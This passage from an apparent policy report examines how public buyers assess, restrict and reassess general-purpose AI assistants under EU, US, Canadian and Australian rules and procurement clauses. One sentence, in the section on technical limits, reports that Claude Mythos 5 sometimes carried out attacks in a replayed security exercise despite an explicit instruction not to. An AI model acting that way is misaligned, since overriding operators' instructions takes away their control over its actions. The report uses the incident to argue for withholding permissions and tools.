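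Because model-level rules leave out the setting in which harm occurs, Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators target uses and their effects, and consider the whole chain of organisations and safeguards behind each use. The high-risk part of the Act already does much of this. It fits the city authority's assistant poorly because it relies on the supplier to describe the use in advance. A rule based on what the deployer actually does would fit better, but supervisors would have to monitor far more organisations.

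### Data protection law follows the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) links the purpose to personal data instead of to a product. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data must collect them for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. In this case the organisation is the city authority, so the supplier's sales materials do not affect the purpose.

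This rule, known as purpose limitation, covers some changes of use that the AI Act would not. Suppose a manager gave the assistant old sick-leave records and asked which employees might benefit from a lighter workload. If the authority had collected the records to administer sick pay, it would need consent, a specific law or evidence that the new purpose was compatible with the old one. Compatibility depends on the link between the purposes, the context in which the authority collected the data, their sensitivity, the consequences for the employees and any safeguards. Health data are subject to further restrictions.

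Ranking applicants is different because people sent their CVs so that the authority could decide whom to hire, and the assistant serves the same purpose. Purpose limitation alone would probably not prevent this use.

The GDPR's rules on assessment are more useful here. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. Article 35(11) requires it to review, where necessary, whether the processing still follows that assessment, at least when the risk changes. A team that used to read every CV and now reads only the assistant's top 20 has changed the risk without changing the purpose. Switching to a new model that tends to invent employment histories could also change the risk.

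Article 35(11) thus ties the review to a change in risk, regardless of the supplier's terms or whether the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. But an organisation must notice that the risk has changed, and the words "where necessary" leave it some room to do nothing. The GDPR also does not cover uses without personal data, such as asking an assistant to check the load on a footbridge.

### Which rules apply now

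The 2026 amendments moved the main dates for high-risk systems and left the earlier duties on model makers in force.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain AI practices, and a duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those makers |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
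| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If the personnel team started ranking applicants in December 2026, the authority would therefore have no duties yet under Articles 25, 27 or 43. It would still have to comply with the GDPR and employment and equality law. It would also have to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though the amended Act does not require it to guarantee any particular level of it.

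The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It is now solely responsible for supervising companies that build AI systems on their own models, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and some systems provided by police forces. It can order access to a system, inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. It can also impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day a company delays complying.

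A company that makes both a model and an office assistant therefore answers to the AI Office for both. The city authority answers to a national supervisor while it is only a deployer, and presumably also if it becomes the provider of a ranking system based on another company's model. In a dispute over whether the supplier's advertising had made the assistant high-risk, the AI Office would oversee the supplier and the national supervisor would oversee the city authority. The AI Office cannot enforce the high-risk duties on recruitment until they apply in December 2027.

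Systems already on the market by December 2027 must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Under the amendments, a system counts as already on the market if the first unit of the same type and model was on sale by then. This rule is easier to apply to a machine made in identical copies than to an assistant whose supplier replaces the model every few months. The assistant could have to comply from its first major update after December 2027, and the authority would depend on the supplier to tell it that the design had changed.

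## Can the permitted uses be fixed in advance by policy or contract?

A buyer that cannot predict how its staff will use a general assistant can try to restrict the uses in advance. Suppose the city authority had allowed staff to use its assistant only for drafting letters and summarising published reports. An assessor could have examined both uses before the authority signed the contract, and the personnel team would have needed permission before asking the assistant for a ranked shortlist.

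On this view, buyers are partly responsible for the difficulty of assessing a general-purpose system because they choose it before deciding what it is for. A buyer that decides the uses first regains most of the advantages of assessing a single-purpose tool, such as one that detects fraud. It can set limits on use in staff rules, the software's settings or the supplier's contract.

### Forbidden unless someone makes a case

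In June 2023, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommended that public bodies restrict access to generative AI tools by default and allow exceptions only where there was an approved business case. The Irish public expenditure department repeated this advice in interim guidelines in early 2024.

The Dutch government reached a similar position in December 2023, mainly for legal reasons. It concluded that when officials used tools such as ChatGPT without a negotiated contract, the suppliers generally could not show that they complied with privacy and copyright law. It therefore barred central government bodies, in principle, from using the tools without such a contract. A ministry could use a tool under its own contract, but it first had to assess the effects on data protection and on the people the algorithm might affect.

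Under the Irish exception, an official had to start from a business need, so somebody had to name a use. The Dutch exception depended more on the contract and the application, so a ministry that had bought a general assistant properly and completed its assessments would still have had to work out what its staff might do with it.

Both governments have since moved towards allowing use under conditions. Ireland's fuller guidelines of May 2025 give public bodies a framework for deciding whether AI suits a task, and separate advice on free generative tools. In April 2025 the Dutch government replaced its provisional position with one for the whole public sector, which permits generative AI under conditions that include examining the risks first.

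These revisions are only weak evidence that the prohibitions had failed. By 2025 suppliers were selling organisations versions with firmer promises about data, which answered part of the Dutch objection. But a default prohibition seems hard to maintain once the same technology is built into ordinary office software.

### Approved uses and technical limits

An organisation that wants a less strict approach can publish a list of approved uses. The council with the general assistant might let all staff draft routine letters, require a manager's approval for summaries of case files, and forbid any use that ranks people or recommends stopping a payment.

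Such a list is hard to word, because an entry like "summarise documents" is too broad to assess. If the council instead writes narrow entries, such as "summarise closed benefit files for training purposes", it will need a great many of them, and staff will have to seek approval for any use the list doesn't cover. At two working days per approval, 60 proposed uses would take one officer about half a year.

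Technical limits apply even when staff forget which uses are permitted. An administrator can restrict who has an account, which folders the assistant can search and which tools it can use. If the assistant has no connection to the payments system, nobody can make it stop a payment, however the request is worded.

Such settings restrict data and tools much better than they restrict tasks. A caseworker who is allowed to paste text into a chat window can paste in a job application. The council could add a filter for identity numbers or bank details, but it would miss a medical history written in plain sentences.

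The council can limit the task itself by removing the chat window. It could, for example, give caseworkers a button that sends the model one closed benefit file with one fixed instruction. The council could then test the product on a sample of files, as it would any single-purpose tool. But somebody has to build and maintain each button, and the council pays for a general-purpose model while using very little of what it can do.

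Where a buyer can withhold a permission or remove a tool from an agent, doing so is far safer than relying on a written prohibition. In the replayed security exercise, even an explicit instruction not to attack did not always stop Claude Mythos 5.

### Writing the use into the contract

An organisation's internal rules and settings do not bind the supplier, which controls the model and most of the information about it, but a contract can. In March 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The clauses are voluntary. They deal only with AI, so a buyer attaches them to a contract that covers price, liability and other terms.

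The parties describe the system and its intended purpose in an annex to the contract. Many of the supplier's duties refer to that description. For a high-risk system, the supplier must look for risks in the intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, and provide matching documentation and instructions. The annex also gives the buyer a say in the description, which under the AI Act comes from the supplier's own materials.

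Under the clauses, a change to the system after delivery is a substantial modification if it alters the intended purpose, and the supplier must then update its documentation. If the city authority asked its supplier to add a recruitment function, for example, the parties would rewrite the annex and the supplier would have to revise the documentation.

However, when the personnel team pastes 400 applications into the existing assistant, nobody has changed the system, and the new use falls outside the annex. The supplier could fairly reply that its assurances never covered recruitment. The annex would help a court or an auditor decide who was responsible, but it would not prompt anyone to notice the new use when it starts.

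The uses of a general assistant are also hard to describe in a contract annex. If the parties write only "office work", the supplier's duty to look for risks in the intended use becomes much weaker. If they list specific uses, they need a way to add more later. EU procurement law restricts large changes to a public contract after its award, but permits changes that the original contract clearly provided for. A buyer that expects to add uses should therefore include the procedure for adding them in the tender, including what the supplier must provide each time and who approves it.

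### Terms for a product that keeps changing

Even if staff keep to an approved list of uses, the supplier may replace the model. M-25-22, Vought's memorandum on buying AI, therefore asks US agencies to include contract terms that apply after the award. These terms should let an agency test the system regularly, return to an earlier version if a new one performs worse, and receive notice when the supplier adds AI features.

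Roll-back is the most demanding of these terms. A supplier that serves thousands of customers from the same model may not want to keep an old version running for one of them, and will eventually withdraw that version. For most buyers, the right to roll back will probably last weeks or months.

GSA has turned some of these ideas into a standard clause, 552.239-7001. It published a first draft in early 2026 and a revised one in June. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency then adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, effective 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

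The June draft exempted language models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause does cover document and productivity tools if a language model is a material feature and the tool handles government data. An assistant inside an office suite will often meet both conditions.

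| Matter | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| A change that makes the model worse | Seven days' notice | Notice within seven days of identifying the change |
| Replacement of a model | 30 days' written notice in advance | Reasonable efforts to give access to the successor for 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) before the switch |
| Testing by the government | Its own benchmarks, which it need not disclose | Its own automated tests, on the system as its staff use it |
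| Suspension | Until the supplier has dealt with performance problems | At any time |

The seven-day rule covers material changes that increase bias, weaken safety guardrails or make the output less accurate or truthful. The supplier must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days begin when the supplier identifies the change, so the notice does not warn the buyer in advance. For the three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, the seven days would have begun only when Anthropic found them.

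The supplier also has to recognise that the model has become worse, and a general-purpose model can improve on average while getting worse at one agency's work. A supplier whose tests show better reasoning and fewer invented facts may not know that the new version leaves more out of summaries of translated statements. In such a case, the agency's right to run its own tests matters more than the notice.

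### What became of the 30 days' notice?

The longer notice period in the June draft covered planned changes. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) and Alston & Bird (2026) both describe a duty to tell the government at least 30 days before a material change. Alston & Bird's examples include adding or replacing a model and changing the controls that protect data.

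The final clause sets a 30-day period for testing. Before the supplier discontinues or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. Neither Will nor Zava mentions a general duty in the final clause to give 30 days' notice, but neither covers every paragraph of the clause.

When a model is replaced, the testing period is more useful than the notice would have been, because the agency can run its old test cases on both versions and compare the results. But a change in data protection controls doesn't give the agency a new model to test, so an agency that relied only on the testing period might not learn of the change until after it had happened.

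The supplier's duty is also weaker if another company controls the model. The supplier must then pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. That notice can be short. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to close on the same day. A buyer that used the dashboard to compare models would have had to rebuild its tests in the same two months.

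### The suppliers' objections

At a public session in July, Menaka Kalaskar of the software company Palantir called both notice periods "unworkable" for companies that sell software as a continuing service, according to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026). Kalaskar also warned that agencies might have to buy the most advanced models through other routes if the main developers refused GSA's terms.

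The second objection was about control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the federal government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir went further and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

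The complaint about timing is fair for a company that adjusts its software every day, since it could not reasonably report each adjustment a month ahead. It is much less convincing for the replacement of a whole model, which Anthropic announced two months ahead with no GSA clause in force. The complaint about control is stronger, because a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model may not know that the model has changed. Most of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied did not document changes in how an existing version behaves. GSA partly addressed this objection by asking only for best efforts in several places, which makes the clause easier for companies to accept but also harder to enforce.

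Reactions to the final version were milder. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, still saw parts that could keep technology companies out of public contracts.

### Why notice of a new model does not reveal a new use

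Under all these terms, the supplier tells the buyer about the product, but a change of use starts with the buyer's own staff. When the personnel team begins to rank applicants with the model, the model does not change, so the supplier has nothing to report and the authority will get the same score if it repeats its benchmark.

The supplier might be able to spot the new use in its own records, but public buyers have good reasons to stop it from looking. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told GSA's July session that a contractor can learn from patterns of use how an agency works and what it may need next. The final clause defines and protects such information as "government usage context". A supplier that complies with the clause will have difficulty warning an agency that its employees have started using the system in a new way.

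One term offers some help in detecting new uses. For agents, the supplier must provide a summary of recorded actions, the sources the system searched and any access by human reviewers, as far as the system performs and records these things. The records could show, for instance, that an assistant bought for drafting had begun to open hundreds of personnel files, but someone at the agency has to read them and look for new uses.

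M-25-22 calls for notice of new features, which is a little more useful than notice of a new model because staff often find new tasks for a new feature. Such notice would not have helped with the shortlist, because the personnel team needed only the text box it already had.

### When the buyer wants no limits

Suppliers set their own limits through usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for example, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and essential government services without human review. A buyer can use such a policy as a ready-made list of forbidden uses, but the supplier wrote it for its own reasons and may change it.

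Some buyers would prefer to set the permitted uses without the supplier. GSA's first draft of its contract clause would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft limited the licence to the purposes of the contract. The final clause overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it, so the scope of the licence determines how much of the supplier's usage policy still applies.

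Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that GSA released that first draft after the government's public break with Anthropic. The break began with the Department of Defense. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude models the department was already using, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

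The department argued that the law and its own policies already governed both matters and that it did not want to use Claude for either. It objected mainly on principle. Elected officials and the military chain of command are accountable for operations, and the department believed a private company should not be able to dictate how they carry them out. It also did not want to depend on how a supplier interpreted its own terms during an operation.

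Anthropic answered that it supported most military uses and did not seek a role in particular operations. It considered current models too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can combine scattered records that the government may lawfully obtain into a detailed picture of a person's life.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which accepted lawful use but also recorded limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, a federal appeals court in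 Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled the underlying dispute.

The department's position follows from buying a general-purpose system, since a buyer that cannot list its future uses will not want to ask a supplier's permission for each one. But if the contract permits every lawful use, the buyer's assessors must consider all of them. If the contract excludes some uses, they can set those aside for as long as the exclusion holds.

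Agencies that had no part in the dispute over surveillance and weapons also lost access to Claude, which they had built into routine work. An assessor examining dependence on a supplier should therefore ask what would happen if the two sides disagreed over terms unrelated to the assessor's own office.

### What use limits prevent, and what they cost

Use limits work best where the buyer can name the harmful use and controls something that use requires. The council can block its assistant's access to child-protection records, and it can deny an agent permission to send email or change a payment. Before the council signs, an assessor can check that these limits exist and try to get round them.

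Limits on use set by policy or contract work much less well for tasks that need only text and a question. At West Midlands Police, a formal ban might only have made the chief constable's denial that the force used AI more convincing. Employees who break a rule to save an hour have a reason to hide it. If they switch to personal accounts, the organisation also loses its logs and the contract's protection for its data.

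Limits on use also do not restrain people who can set them aside. A list of approved uses at the National Endowment for the Humanities would have protected grant holders only if the DOGE officials who controlled the grant terminations had felt bound by it.

The value lost depends on how much the limits cover. Most of the generative AI uses that US agencies listed for 2024 supported their internal work. Many of these could do little damage, but under a default prohibition they all have to wait for a business case. Nobody seems to have measured how much useful work the Irish and Dutch restrictions prevented, or how much of it staff did anyway, so weighing the two drawbacks is a matter of judgement.

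For most offices, a short list of forbidden uses combined with tight permissions looks better than trying to list everything staff may do. Staff can remember five prohibitions, and an administrator can enforce some of them through settings. The council would still have to accept that it had not assessed every permitted task. If it cannot accept that, it should consider buying a narrower product.

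Contract terms about the model are also worth having, particularly the right to test a successor while the old version is still running. But an agency needs its own test cases before the 30 days begin, and someone has to be responsible for rerunning them when a notice arrives.

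## How does reassessment during use work, and is it done?

A warning that the supplier has changed its model is of little use unless the buyer then reviews its risk assessment. The US, Canadian and Australian governments all require some form of continuous reassessment. In the US, an April 2026 deadline and several later audits provide some evidence of whether agencies comply.

### Schedules, triggers and monitoring

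A scheduled review takes place whether or not anyone has noticed a change. The council with the general assistant might reopen its assessment every January, ask each department what it now uses the assistant for, and repeat its old tests. The drawback is that a use that starts in February could run for eleven months before anyone examines it.

A review after a defined change can come much sooner. The council lists in advance the events that will reopen the assessment, such as a new model, a new data connection or a new group of residents affected. But someone has to learn of the event and recognise that it is on the list.

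Monitoring can supply the missing information. An administrator can read a sample of the logs, managers can compare summaries with the original files, and the complaints team can pass on errors that residents report. Their findings may trigger an immediate review. They can also be used in the January review, which would otherwise rely on last year's answers.

### The US duty follows the use

Vought's April 2025 memorandum on using AI, M-25-21, requires an agency to complete an impact assessment before a high-impact use begins, regardless of when it bought the system. An agency could license an assistant for 10,000 employees without an assessment if it planned only low-impact uses. It would need one before a benefits office began stopping payments based on the assistant's summaries, even though the agency had bought nothing new.

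This rule makes a general-purpose system much easier to assess, because the assessor can wait until there is a purpose, data and a group of affected people to describe. But the agency has to find out what the benefits office is planning.

After deployment, the agency must update the assessment periodically, "as appropriate". The memorandum sets no interval, but each assessment must contain a timetable for reassessment and a procedure to follow after a significant modification. An agency could choose to reassess a fraud tool every six months and interview transcription software every three years, and the person who signs for the risk would at least see that choice.

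The agency must also test the AI and have people review its use periodically, where feasible. It must design this monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, the data or the context of use. Where appropriate, staff and the public must be able to send feedback, which may reveal a use that nobody had reported.

Under the memorandum, agencies that cannot see inside the supplier's model can test it before deployment by sending requests to the service and studying the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and obtaining the results. An agency that keeps its requests can send them again after every update.

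### When has a use changed enough?

M-25-21 defines a significant modification as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact. The change must be large enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading to users, overseers or the people affected. The definition explicitly includes significant changes to context, scope or intended purpose.

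Suppose an agency has assessed an assistant that summarises disability claims for officers who also read each file. A new model that leaves out medical evidence more often would be a significant modification, while a redesigned menu would not. If the officers stopped reading the files, that would probably count too, even with the same software. The definition suits general-purpose systems well because it depends on whether the old assessment is still accurate, rather than on the version number, which may change without affecting anything that matters to claimants.

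The provision on reassessment refers to modifications "to an underlying AI system", which sounds narrower than the definition. An agency might therefore argue that it need not reassess an unchanged system with a new purpose, but this would be hard to defend because the definition mentions purpose.

A more serious limit is that these duties cover only high-impact uses. If officers use the assistant only to draft letters, there is no assessment to reopen and no required monitoring that might reveal a change. A chief AI officer may decide at any time that a use has become high-impact, but the memorandum does not require regular checks.

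The memorandum encourages agencies to let the officials accountable for the result accept the risk, at the lowest appropriate level. These officials know the work best but may also want the tool themselves, so an independent reviewer within the agency must comment on the assessment before anyone signs it. As a further check, an internal policy at the IRS, the federal tax agency, lets the agency's senior adviser on AI override a finding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact.

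### Pilots and waivers

Pilot programmes limited in scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices, including the impact assessment, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, and the agency must track the certifications centrally. People who deal with the AI should be able to opt out when possible.

This exemption is reasonable because agencies often learn what a system is useful for through a small trial. But the memorandum sets no maximum number of users or months. Staff are also likely to try the most new tasks during a trial of a general assistant, so the exemption may apply when the assistant's uses are changing fastest.

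A chief AI officer can also waive individual practices for a particular system, but only if the officer finds in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The memorandum sets no interval for the assessment itself.

### How Canada and Australia reopen an assessment

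Canada and Australia also attach the duty to the use of a system, but they define the relevant uses and changes differently.

| | United States | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that need an assessment | High-impact uses | Uses that make or support an administrative decision | Uses that meet any of five criteria |
| Change that reopens it | A significant modification, including a new context, scope or purpose | A change in functionality or scope | A material change in scope, usage or operation |
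| Interval | The agency chooses | The department chooses | At least every 12 months for high-risk uses |
| Who is responsible | The official who accepts the risk, after an independent review | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | An approving officer, with a board or senior executive over high-risk uses |

Under Canada's rules, an administrative decision is one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts examples by what a system does. The directive applies to a system that summarises a client's information so that an officer can decide on eligibility, but not to one that summarises an unclassified news article for colleagues. It also covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that only directs clients to government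 websites. A single general assistant could do all of these things.

The Canadian rule therefore applies earlier than the American one when officers gradually come to rely on an assistant. In the US, the duty begins only once the output is a principal basis for the decision, whereas a Canadian department should have assessed the use before an officer relied on any of the assistant's summaries.

Canada is also stricter about pilots. Even a small trial is covered if its output contributes to decisions about real clients. Only research and tests that affect nobody's case, such as those on sample data, are exempt. This seems fairer to claimants, who lose the same payment whether or not the department calls its system a pilot.

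A department whose staff use an assistant for brainstorming has no algorithmic impact assessment to update, because that use falls outside the directive. Departments must still follow the ordinary rules on privacy, security and information management for such uses. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) also refers them to a separate guide on generative AI.

### Which changes count in Canada

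The Government of Canada gives examples of modifications that bring a system from before April 2020 under the directive: upgrading its analytical capabilities, changing the population of clients affected, and using it to deliver a related or different service. The government does not count routine maintenance, security patches, moving the system unchanged to the cloud, or retraining that has no significant effect on what the system can do. Newer systems need an updated assessment after a significant modification, and the same examples are a sensible guide to what counts as significant.

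An official can apply most of this list more easily than the US definition, because it is usually clear whether a system now serves a different group of people. The list helps less when a supplier replaces one language model with another. The new model could be an upgrade in analytical capability, or it could make no significant difference to the department's work, and the department would have to run tests to find out.

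Departments must also review their assessments on a schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews if a system handles many cases, affects many clients, works in a fast-changing environment or falls into one of the two highest impact levels. Departments must now approve each revised assessment, which makes a named official answerable for it. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed this requirement. Before that, departments only had to review and update their assessments.

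Some of Canada's requirements suit older kinds of software better than general-purpose AI. An earlier text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to obtain and keep every released version of the proprietary components in a decision system. These copies would be very useful for comparing versions, but a supplier that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers is unlikely to hand them over. The same text required the head of the department to approve systems at the third impact level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve those at the fourth.

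### Australia's rule for uses that seemed harmless

The second version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds most central government bodies. They must check every new use against a set of criteria during the design phase. According to the agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), a use is in scope if any of these apply:

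- its misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm
- it will materially influence administrative decisions
- the public may interact with the AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review
- its design involves personal, sensitive or security-classified data
- the Digital Transformation Agency has directed that it is an elevated risk.

An in-scope use needs an impact assessment before deployment. The officials in charge should revise their answers when data sources, functions or user groups change, and record the revisions in a review log. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* also recommends that government bodies monitor changes made by vendors, and suggests using the contract to ask for information about updates.

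The most useful provision for a general assistant is the Australian rule on out-of-scope uses. A government body may go ahead with these uses, but if their scope, usage or operation changes materially, it must check whether they are now in scope. For example, a body that uses an assistant to draft routine letters must check again if staff begin using it to draft refusals of benefits. This still depends on someone noticing that the letters have changed. The US memorandum does not explicitly require such a check for low-impact uses.

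General assistants are hard to classify under the criteria. The guidance treats grammar checks and internet searches with AI functions as incidental uses that the policy need not cover. An assistant can do much more than that, but because it accepts whatever staff type, it is hard to say whether its design involves personal data. A body that classified the whole product once could defend either answer, so it would do better to classify each main use.

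Australia's Department of Finance is developing and running GovAI Chat, a general-purpose assistant for public servants. In a statement collected by ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University, the department says it supports its own staff in low-risk uses. To keep their use low-risk, it needs some way to see what they do with the tool.

It is too early to know how well the new rules work. Australian bodies have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing new uses, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones.

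### Can a regulator approve changes in advance?

Manufacturers of medical devices, including those that use AI, must normally seek a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a plan for certain future changes along with the device, which the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

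The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against fixed criteria and releasing the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. The manufacturer can later make a change exactly as planned without a new FDA review, but any change outside the plan is subject to the normal rules.

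The manufacturer of software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from another make of scanner, and to release the new version only if it still detects at least 95 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The FDA can judge this plan before the new version exists because it knows the task, the kind of change and the result that would count as failure.

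A council could use the same idea for its supplier's updates. It could agree in advance to accept any new model that omits no more of the essential facts than the old one in its trial on 300 closed benefit files, and send the rest to a full review. It would need to refresh the files occasionally, since claims and rules change. The trial would cover only summaries of benefit files, but a routine update would no longer require a long meeting.

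The idea does not work for uses that the council cannot list. If a personnel team starts ranking job applicants, the benefit files are no help in testing this, and nobody has decided what an acceptable ranking would be. A plan that allowed "any office task the model performs well" would have no test data and no definition of "well", so the council would be approving uses without assessing them.

Under the FDA's guidance, planned changes should similarly keep a device within its intended use. The plan also governs what the manufacturer does to the device, so it would not record a doctor's decision to use an authorised device for a purpose that is not on its label. Most new uses of a general assistant begin with a similar decision by the user.

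Some new uses could still be approved as a group. The council might let staff extend benefit summaries to a second benefit if the forms, the readers and the consequences are much the same, and a sample of 100 files meets the existing standard. Vought similarly tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. Group approval works for variations on a known task if somebody has decided beforehand which variations it covers.

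### The deadline of 3 April 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies a year to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses and required them to stop any use that did not comply. Some were far from ready as the deadline approached. Hansen reported in the trade publication MeriTalk that the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, which included biometric matching and vehicle tracking, and had not finished its work on fail-safes and continuous monitoring. Other parts of the Department of Justice with high-impact uses had not finished either.

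For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their published lists of AI uses.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had complied; listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Said it had complied; filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four |
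| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not completed |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one high-impact use; had not met all the requirements for another |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
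| General Services Administration | Published a list without risk levels; said it had not had to stop any use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Did not reply and had not published an updated list |

NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency had missed at least part of the deadline by their own published accounts, and State's entries also had gaps. Whether the last five departments complied is less certain, because they may have done unpublished work. Homeland Security had also been operating at limited capacity for more than 50 days during a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected this excuse because the department had known the date for a year. One of the department's high-impact uses is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets law enforcement agents photograph people and confirm their identity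 by biometric matching.

Few agencies used waivers. The Energy Department waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact. More often, agencies reclassified a use or took it out of service. Taking a tool out of service may be a good result, because the memorandum requires agencies to stop uses that don't comply, but outsiders have a harder time judging a reclassification.

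The Energy Department's two reclassified entries were both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One was Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants and agents, and the other was Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general assistant. The new classification may well be right for most of what the laboratory's staff do with them, but an entry for a whole product cannot determine whether a particular use is high-impact. If a manager there used Copilot to choose which job applicants to interview, that use would need its own decision.

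### What auditors found later

In September 2026 two watchdogs reported on agencies that still had problems after the deadline. One of them, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, audited the IRS. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the auditors looked at the records for five AI uses. One had documents describing how staff had tested it, and the other four had no testing documentation.

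Five uses are too few to support a percentage for the whole IRS, which uses AI for hundreds of purposes (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). But the agency also agreed to complete by November 2026 the missing impact assessments for the high-impact uses it had already deployed. That date is seven months after the deadline.

At the Small Business Administration (SBA), the inspector general found no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but the pilot was missing from its list of AI uses. The inspector general believed the pilot was a high-impact use. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

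The inspector general has the better argument on the facts reported, because M-25-21 presumes that fraud detection is high-impact. The SBA might have claimed the exemption for pilots instead, but its chief AI officer would have had to certify the pilot. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better way to identify high-impact uses.

All this evidence concerns the first assessment of a use, and none of these reports includes figures on how often agencies have reopened an assessment because a supplier changed the model or staff changed the purpose. Agencies that had not finished their first assessments by the autumn of 2026 can hardly have repeated them, so the US rules on reassessment remain largely untested.

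### Does repeated review become paperwork?

One objection to reassessment is that people who fill in the same form every year will copy last year's answers. The reviewer then signs a file that looks complete, and the time spent on it could have gone to checking the assistant's work. Vought shares some of this concern. In M-25-21, he tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to keep risk management in proportion to the expected risk.

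The deadline offers some support for the objection. Veterans Affairs filled in nine fields for each of 90 uses, but an outsider cannot tell from those 810 entries how carefully officials tested a tool that helps doctors review breast examinations.

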